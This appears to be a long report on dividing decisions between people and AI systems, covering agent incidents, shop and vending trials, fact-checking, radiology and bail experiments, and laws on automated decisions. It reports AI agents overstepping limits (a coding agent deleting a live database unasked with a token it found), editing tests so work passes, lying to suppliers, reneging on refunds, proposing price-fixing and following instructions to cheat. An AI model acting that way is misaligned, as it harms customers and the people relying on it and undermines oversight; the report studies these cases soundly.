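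Even in software, tests and version history give limited protection. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and an agent that can edit the tests may change them so that its work passes. Version history restores files, but it can't undo a leaked password, a payment or a sent email. It also usually excludes a company's customer data, because that data changes every minute and is kept in a database. In Anthropic's study, installing fixes on live websites was among the riskier kinds of action, at 3.6 on a ten-point scale.

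### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its live database in April 2026 when a coding agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it found that a login credential did not match. It deleted the volume to try to solve the problem, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day.

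To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, and he had not realised that it also let its holder delete data. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups inside it, so the command deleted both. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. The latest copy he could find elsewhere was three months old, and he spent the weekend helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails.

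When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the practice system and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the real cause. It does show that the agent's instructions included the rules, but they did not prevent the deletion, just as Knight Capital's unconnected $2 million limit did not prevent its losses.

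The agent's guess did damage because of what the token allowed. A token that could only manage web addresses, or a backup stored elsewhere, would have made the guess harmless. Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Railway's design was certainly dangerous, but PocketOS had left a working token where the agent could read it. A human supervisor would have had little chance of preventing the deletion, because they would have had to notice the command and stop it within seconds. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions take effect only after a delay, which makes them reversible, as changes to code are.

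### A shop with an AI in charge

Running a shop involves easier decisions than hiring or sentencing, and its usual aim, profit, is easy to measure. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set up the trial, and its staff restocked the shelves. The agent chose the stock, found suppliers, set the prices and talked to customers over the office's messaging system.

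By Anthropic's account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It gave staff a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

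The agent had been told to make a profit, but it had no way to weigh that goal against a customer's request. Anthropic suspected that the agent's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree. The agent also lacked a simple check, which any shop's till could make, that each price was above cost.

AI agents had looked more capable in simulated shops. A few weeks before the trial, Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the one in the office, started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs. The one person who tried the same task finished with $844. Results varied widely between runs, and every model sometimes failed badly, for instance by assuming that an order had arrived when it had not. The simulated customers bought according to a formula based on price and could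 not plead for a discount or ask for tungsten, so the test left out most of what went wrong in the office.

Later models did much better in simulation but had a different problem. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year in the test's second version. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs found that the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers about rival quotes, and, in a version with competing machines, proposed that they all fix their prices. Unlike the office agent, which had given too much weight to pleasing people, this one gave too little weight to honesty, which the score did not measure. A real owner would have wanted a profit without fraud, but would probably not have thought to put that in the instructions.

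The office shop also improved in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Newer models ran it with better records of what each item had cost, and weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding an AI manager to impose discipline helped much less. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment, such as discounts and refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper, so it probably shared the tendency to agree to requests, as Catalini and colleagues would expect when one AI checks another. Both agents also supported signing a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

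## Experiments comparing humans, AI systems and the two together

Anthropic's office shop showed how well an agent could run a small business by itself, but not whether a person with the final say would have run it better. To find that out, researchers have to give the same decisions to people, to an AI, and to people working with the AI. Many trials never test the AI alone. Even if doctors diagnose better with an AI than without one, the AI might have done better still on its own.

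### Dividing cases by the AI's confidence

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested people, an AI system and the two together on fact-checking. In 2024 they paid American adults 35 cents for each statement they correctly marked as true or false. The statements came from Wikipedia, and about two-thirds were true. Participants could search the web. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. It estimated the probability that each statement was true. The economists adjusted these estimates using known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true.

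In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's probability, *x*, for each statement. The economists then estimated *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people got right at each value of *x*. An AI deciding alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If this probability is higher than *V*(*x*), the AI should decide, and otherwise a person should.

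At *x* = 50% the AI was only guessing, while people were right 62% of the time. Below 33% and above 69%, the AI alone did better, even though people could see its estimate and had only to follow it. About 2,000 new participants then tried several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
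| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best arrangement of people and AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, and nearly all of that gain came from sending each statement to the better judge. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Even a formula that made the best possible use of each person's stated opinion and the AI's estimate would have reached only 75.3%. Giving people the final say on everything, with the AI as adviser, did slightly worse than using the AI alone.

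Some invented numbers show why dividing the work can matter more than helping people with it. Suppose a website has 1,000 claims to check, and its AI is confident about 600 of them and unsure about 400:

| Who decides | Correct, confident cases | Correct, unsure cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 450 | 260 | 710 |
| AI alone | 540 | 220 | 760 |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 510 | 264 | 774 |
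| AI when confident, otherwise people | 540 | 260 | 800 |
| The same, with the AI's estimate shown | 540 | 264 | 804 |

Splitting the work gives 40 more correct answers than the AI alone, and showing people the AI's estimates adds another 4. Splitting the work also saves people time. At 47 seconds a claim, the average in the first stage of the experiment, they would need about 13 hours to check all 1,000 claims and about 5 hours to check 400.

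The split works only if the AI's confidence is accurate. If the AI were right in 70% of the cases it was confident about, instead of 90%, the split would produce 680 correct answers, fewer than people manage alone. A firm needs plenty of past cases with known answers to set the cut-offs, and has to recheck the cut-offs when its cases change. The experiment also counted every mistake as equally bad, so a firm for which some mistakes are worse than others would need different cut-offs.

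Participants failed to follow the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimates properly would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was uncertain, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. In that model, a firm may prefer a worse AI because it keeps staff alert. That would have gained the firm nothing here, because the reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly.

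In the August 2026 version of the paper, the economists estimated how the results would change if the older GPT-4o were replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model, with web access. Sol alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division of statements between people and Sol would leave people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

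The economists did not run the experiment again, so these figures assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Errors in the answer key also matter at this level of accuracy. When the economists examined 20 statements that Sol had supposedly got wrong, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Professional fact-checkers would probably add more than amateurs who spend less than a minute on each statement. Even so, the amount people added on this task fell from useful to nearly nothing in two years.

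### Radiologists and an AI from 2019

Professionals had much the same difficulty in an earlier experiment by an overlapping team. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first issued in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research system trained on about 224,000 X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. In one version, each radiologist judged the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the economists could see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

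CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve diagnoses. CheXpert had only the image, so this is direct evidence that people can know something useful that the machine lacks. For example, a shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, which would be in the doctor's notes.

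The radiologists were bad at combining their own evidence with the AI's. In a model that gives each source a weight, where 1 is right for independent evidence, they gave the AI 0.26. Suppose a disease has an even chance to begin with, and the radiologist still thinks so after reading the scan, but the AI puts it at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The right conclusion is 90%. At a weight of 0.26, the odds become 9^0.26, or about 1.8 to 1, and the radiologist concludes 64%. The online fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8, which would lead to 85% in the same example. But they gave their own opinion a weight of 1.6, so they treated 80% confidence as if it were 90%. A hospital might therefore train its doctors to trust the AI more, whereas a website with amateur checkers should try to make them trust themselves less.

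The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The same mistake underlies Amin and colleagues' threshold for full automation. Because of both errors, the best policy sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its prediction, and few cases to a radiologist working with the AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the experiment, later joined the physician Eric Topol in calling for separate roles for radiologists and AI, in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarises.

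The economists had no certain diagnoses to compare these opinions with, so they used the average view of five experienced chest radiologists. A participant who noticed something most of the five had missed would therefore be scored lower for it. The AI's age is a bigger limitation, because CheXpert could not read a doctor's notes and current language models can. The radiologists' advantage from the clinical history may therefore have shrunk wherever hospitals let an AI see those records.

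Doctors can still read every scan when they and an AI have separate roles. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which enrolled more than 100,000 women from 2021, compared the usual routine, in which two radiologists read every scan, with one in which an AI sorted the scans by risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans and two read those with the highest risk. Radiologists in that group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The AI decided which scans got a second reader, and people made every other decision. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it shows that this division of work beats the old routine but not that the radiologists were essential to it.

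### Averages across hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments. The studies came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI in them was older than ChatGPT. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Performance fell on tasks that involved making a decision, and gains were greater on tasks that involved creating something, such as text. On average, combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

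The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. The review had reached 420 papers by October 2026. The pattern was similar, with people and AI together scoring 0.53 higher than people alone but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons behind these figures included the AI working alone, so the shortfall rests on much less evidence than the gain. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models tested were probably well out of date when the studies appeared.

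Doing as well as the better of people or AI alone is a demanding standard for a combination, partly because of chance. If people and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher in any given experiment, and a combination that is just as good will seem to fall short. With 50 results for each, this effect would average about 0.08 standard deviations, which could explain some, but not most, of the 0.35 shortfall.

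Results varied greatly around these averages. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert quiz players working with 16 AI agents over 24 matches, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The players could choose when to hand over a question and when to accept a suggestion. They missed a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.5%. Expert players know different things from a language model and have some sense of what they do not know, which may be why they did better than the online fact-checkers.

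Teams in the 2026 review also tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. It agrees with the fact-checking and screening results, in which the division was deliberate. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divide up a single case in *When Should Humans Step In?*. Their method has an AI assess every aspect of the case, then works out which aspects are worth a human expert's time. They tested it on peer review, where a person might check a paper's originality and leave its clarity to the AI.

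### When judges and managers overrule an algorithm

Judges and managers overrule algorithms in cases with real consequences, but it is harder to tell whether they are right to do so. In American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Defendants are presumed innocent, so jail is meant for those most likely to miss their court date or commit a crime if released. More than 60% of Americans live where a risk score informs these decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

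Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge jails 30 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would have released 10 of those 30. Nobody knows whether those 10 would have come to court. Released defendants with similar files are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have jailed the 10 for something not in their files, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

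Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the differences between judges to partly solve the problem that nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court. They studied New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and trained a machine-learning model to predict who would miss a court date. Defendants there come before whichever judge is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 7 of those 10 had in fact failed to appear, the remaining 80 would include 11 failures, compared with the strict judge's 14. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the algorithm selects only from people whom a judge released.

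By wider estimates, the city could have used the algorithm to cut crime (including missed court dates) by up to 25% without jailing more people, or to jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like similar defendants who were released, so they are less certain than the comparison between judges.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who, unlike those in the previous study, saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events.

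An override can have three quite different causes, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | Likely sign in the records | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The judge learns that a relative will drive the defendant to court | Overrides turn out better than the algorithm's choices | Keep the power to override, or record the information |
| Error | The judge reacts to a notorious crime in the news | Overrides turn out worse on everything the judge might care about | Limit overrides or retrain the judge |
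| Different aims | The judge wants a single parent to keep her job | Worse on the algorithm's measure, better on another | Settle the aim, then change the algorithm or the judge's instructions |

The last two are easy to confuse. A judge who releases a risky defendant for the sake of the defendant's children will seem mistaken to anyone who counts only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked other outcomes that judges might care about, and found that the algorithm could also have reduced violent crime and racial disparities in jailing. This makes error the more likely explanation for much of the gap, but the court's records do not show how jail affected each defendant's family.

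Hiring has the same problem of missing outcomes. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that adopted a test for low-skilled service jobs. A formula that predates modern AI rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. After firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the formula more often hired people who left sooner.

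At the firms for which the economists had output data, they found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work. Most of these overrides were therefore probably mistakes, at least in jobs where employers care a lot about how long people stay. The result would be less persuasive for a research director, whose best hire might leave after two years.

These studies undermine the general claim that people should keep the final say because they know the case better. Many know something extra but still decide worse because they give it too much weight. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest letting only some judges override the algorithm. A court that tried this would need to test the chosen judges on new cases, since a few judges in any group will have a good record by luck.

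### Choosing which experiment to run

Judges and managers usually choose between a few options that someone else has laid out, but a scientist deciding what to try next has no such list. People often cite this kind of choice as an example of judgement that machines lack. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested this kind of judgement on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The person or model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming, to separate the choice of experiments from coding skill.

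Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the best human attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved much more slowly.

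The strongest experts still had one better habit than the models. They first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none in 540 of the models' submissions or in the experts' submissions, so originality is no reason to prefer people for tasks of this kind.

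Agrawal and colleagues, however, define judgement narrowly as working out what an outcome is worth, and in TasteVal a scoring program had already done that. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring rule in four tasks and gave only a general description of the aim. Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had been able to use the scores. The result still suggests that the models succeeded partly because people had stated the goal exactly.

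TasteVal did not test the choice of which problem to work on, but TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, comes closer. The task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. This measures agreement with people, not whether the research would have succeeded. The researchers' own first ratings agreed with those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance, though agreement improved after they discussed the proposals. Human judgement about which problems matter may therefore be less reliable than the 77% implies.

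The claim that judgement stays with people is therefore too broad. An AI can now choose experiments better than experts when someone has set the problem and how to score it, just as it can prove a theorem that someone has chosen. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can choose the problem better than experts. TasteVal did not test whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone, because the experts had to design their experiments without AI help.

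### Keeping control and passing on blame

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments, on hiring and on forecasting, in which participants could hand decisions to an AI agent or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, so a general wish to decide for oneself explains their reluctance better than distrust of machines does.

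This is firmer evidence than surveys of how much people want to delegate, because the participants had money at stake. Suppose a correct forecast pays $2, a participant is right 65% of the time, and the agent is right 80% of the time. Keeping the decision then costs the participant 30 cents on average. Someone who understands this and still keeps the decision must value control at 30 cents or more. Someone who doesn't believe the 80% figure is mistaken about the odds, and better information might change their mind. In real life, keeping control may lead to a missed diagnosis rather than the loss of 30 cents, and far fewer people would knowingly accept that.

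Misjudgement certainly plays some part. Ellis and Huang found that people greatly overestimated the difference in accuracy between the two AI agents they could choose from. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, with a language model available as an adviser, as a coach that commented on their ideas, or as a delegate that bargained for them. They liked the adviser best but earned most when the delegate was available. People who had access to the delegate but did not use it also gained, because other people's delegates made them better offers. Someone who keeps control may therefore deprive others of a benefit as well.

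People sometimes hand a decision over so that they can profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the number they reported from a die roll, so lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. In another version, participants didn't have to ask for a lie. They only set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out the rest, and fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

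The researchers also had people write instructions for human agents and for language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. The models were far more likely than the human agents to follow an instruction to cheat. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Newer models may refuse more often, but the behaviour of the people setting the dial does not depend on the model's generation. A person asked to cheat can refuse or report it, and a firm that replaces its staff with AI agents loses that check. This is a reason to keep people involved regardless of their accuracy, and to make those who set an agent's goals state them plainly.

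### Rare disasters, disputed answers and fading skills

Short experiments are poor at detecting rare disasters. The radiology study used 324 patients, so a problem that affects one patient in 10,000 had only about a 3% chance of appearing. Yet such cases can outweigh everything the experiment did measure. Across 10,000 cases, the best division of work in the fact-checking study would make 160 fewer mistakes than the AI alone. If a disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as one of those mistakes, a single disaster outweighs all 160. A person might prevent a disaster by stopping the AI's worst mistake, or cause one by overruling the AI in the one case where it had correctly detected a serious danger.

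Almost all of these studies also needed questions with an agreed answer. The Wikipedia statements were politically neutral, and the radiologists' answers were compared with those of an expert panel. There is no agreed answer for a disputed political claim or a prison sentence, so nobody can calculate whose decisions are more accurate. The law may reserve such decisions for a person in any case.

Most experiments last an hour or a few weeks, which is too short to show whether people lose skills they no longer use. Vaccaro and colleagues say their averages cannot settle this. The best-known warning comes from four Polish clinics, where doctors had begun using an AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) report that, in colonoscopies done without the AI, these doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.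 This was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed over the same months.

Selective automation could add to the shortage of trained beginners that Catalini and colleagues expect, because it leaves people only the cases that are hard for the AI. In the fact-checking estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, people would check about one statement in seven. If lack of practice lowered their accuracy on those statements by 3 points, keeping them involved would no longer have any advantage.

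## Laws and liability rules that reserve decisions for people

Laws that require a person to make or review a decision are good evidence of what societies permit but poor evidence of what works, because legislators usually write them before anyone has measured whether that person improves the decisions.

### When a score counts as a decision

The best-known general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the law's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

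A company may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring among the purposes for which legislators may authorise automated decisions, so even this fairly strict law can allow software that blocks card payments.

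In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose how it weighted the data and argued that its clients made the decisions.

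In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low enough. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

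The ruling does not define "strongly" with a number. A high refusal rate among low scorers is not enough to show that loan officers relied strongly on the scores, because the officers, like the police in Durham, may have reached the same view on their own. Courts have to look at what the staff actually do. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did so and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

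Automation gave OQ extra rights, but it worked against the taxpayer in the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer had used a template to produce a letter telling him that a lump sum would settle his debt. He paid it, and the tax office then asked for more interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of deciding, so the taxpayer had no decision to rely on.

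### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets design requirements for AI systems in high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and border control. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The person must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. An organisation that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

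Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people usually have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. An employer could therefore let software reject applicants automatically and still comply with Article 14, but the employer would also have to satisfy the GDPR.

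No company has to comply with Article 14 of the AI Act yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the Act's main requirements for these systems. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. It will be some years before anyone can measure what Article 14 achieves.

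### Looser rules on automated decisions

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a change, in force since 5 February 2026, from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British company can now automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract or consent. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

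Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Clicking "confirm" on a list of rejected applicants would probably not count as meaningful involvement, but it is hard to define what would. The UK's data regulator, the ICO (2026), cites evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently. It has also asked employers to review their automated recruitment, according to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*.

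The EU may move part of the way in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. The change matters a great deal because a bank employee can nearly always assess a loan by hand. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that a looser Article 22 could turn human intervention into a formality. A June draft of the member states' position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to keep the clarification about contracts.

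The member states agreed their position in October. They cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament has agreed its own, which is expected in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two sides settle on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Why legislators want a person involved

Laws reserve some decisions for people partly because someone must answer for harm, and a machine cannot pay compensation or lose a professional licence. The philosopher Andreas Matthias warned in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control it, and blaming them may then seem unfair.

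Courts can partly close this gap without requiring a person to take part in each decision. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability requires an identifiable company with money or insurance, but that company can still automate every decision.

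The second reason is that people should be able to contest decisions that affect them. OQ thought some of SCHUFA's data was wrong, and she was best placed to know. Supporters of this right also think people deserve reasons from someone who can listen and change the outcome. When the Commission drafted the GDPR's predecessor in 1992, it also worried that officials might defer to a computer's answer because it looked objective.

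A third argument is that programmers have no authority to exercise public power. Judges and tax inspectors can give orders because a legislature created their offices, and voters can replace the legislature. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the lawyer Danielle Citron described how programmers in Colorado put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. They had in effect changed welfare policy, although nobody had elected or appointed them to do so.

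Under German administrative law, public authorities have been able since 2017 to automate a decision fully if a law authorises the automation and the decision leaves no room for discretion. A computer may therefore calculate a fixed charge but may not decide whether someone's hardship deserves an exemption. This rule resembles the distinction between closed and open settings, but it depends on legal authority rather than ability, so an AI that judged hardship more consistently than officials would still need permission from the legislature.

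### When the overseer cannot do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He cites evidence much like the experiments in which judges and managers overrode algorithms and did worse.

A well-meant rule requiring human review can increase errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 20 wrong. An official then reviews every file at a rate of 100 a day, which gives her about four minutes for each. She corrects 30% of the errors but wrongly changes 1% of the good decisions. This fixes 6 mistakes and adds about 10 new ones, so the total rises from 20 to about 24.

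Green's second objection is that such policies make it easier to adopt bad algorithms. An agency that could not defend a faulty system on its merits can point to the official who has the final say. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

The official may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. They absorb the blame when a system fails, which protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator. The case of the pedestrian killed by Uber's test car in 2018 fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment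 in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching television, but Uber had given her a task that people do badly.

Defenders of oversight reply that organisations can fix the causes of these failures. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four conditions: an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The official with four minutes a file lacks adequate access to information, and the Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides lacked the power to change the outcome. Green would accept much of this, since he too wants evidence about the particular overseer. He disagrees with the current laws mainly about who has to produce that evidence and when.

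The objection is also weaker against a right to contest a decision than against a duty to monitor. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 claimants appeal, including 10 of the 20 whose cases the algorithm got wrong. A quarter of the files the reviewer sees then contain an error, compared with 2% before, and she can spend 25 times as long on each in the same working hours. Claimants may also provide new information. But the other 10 claimants with wrong decisions never appeal, perhaps because they do not realise that anything went wrong.

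Legislators can deal with Elish's problem by placing liability somewhere other than on the individual operator. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences arising from how an approved car drives itself. Fines under the AI Act also fall mainly on the organisations that make or use a system, though an employer can still dismiss the employee who was meant to watch it.

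### Permission by stages in medicine

Medical regulators have allowed some AI systems to decide alone, after tests on narrow tasks. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for damage to the retina. It was the first such device to give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

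In a study of 900 patients at 10 clinics, the system detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 had more than mild disease, it would refer about 87 of them, miss 13, and needlessly refer about 95 others. A needless referral leads to an extra eye examination. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next test to catch it. The FDA excluded pregnant patients because the disease can progress very quickly during pregnancy.

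The developer took out malpractice insurance for the device. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that makers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures. Otherwise, a family doctor who cannot read a retinal image would be liable for a diagnosis she could not check.

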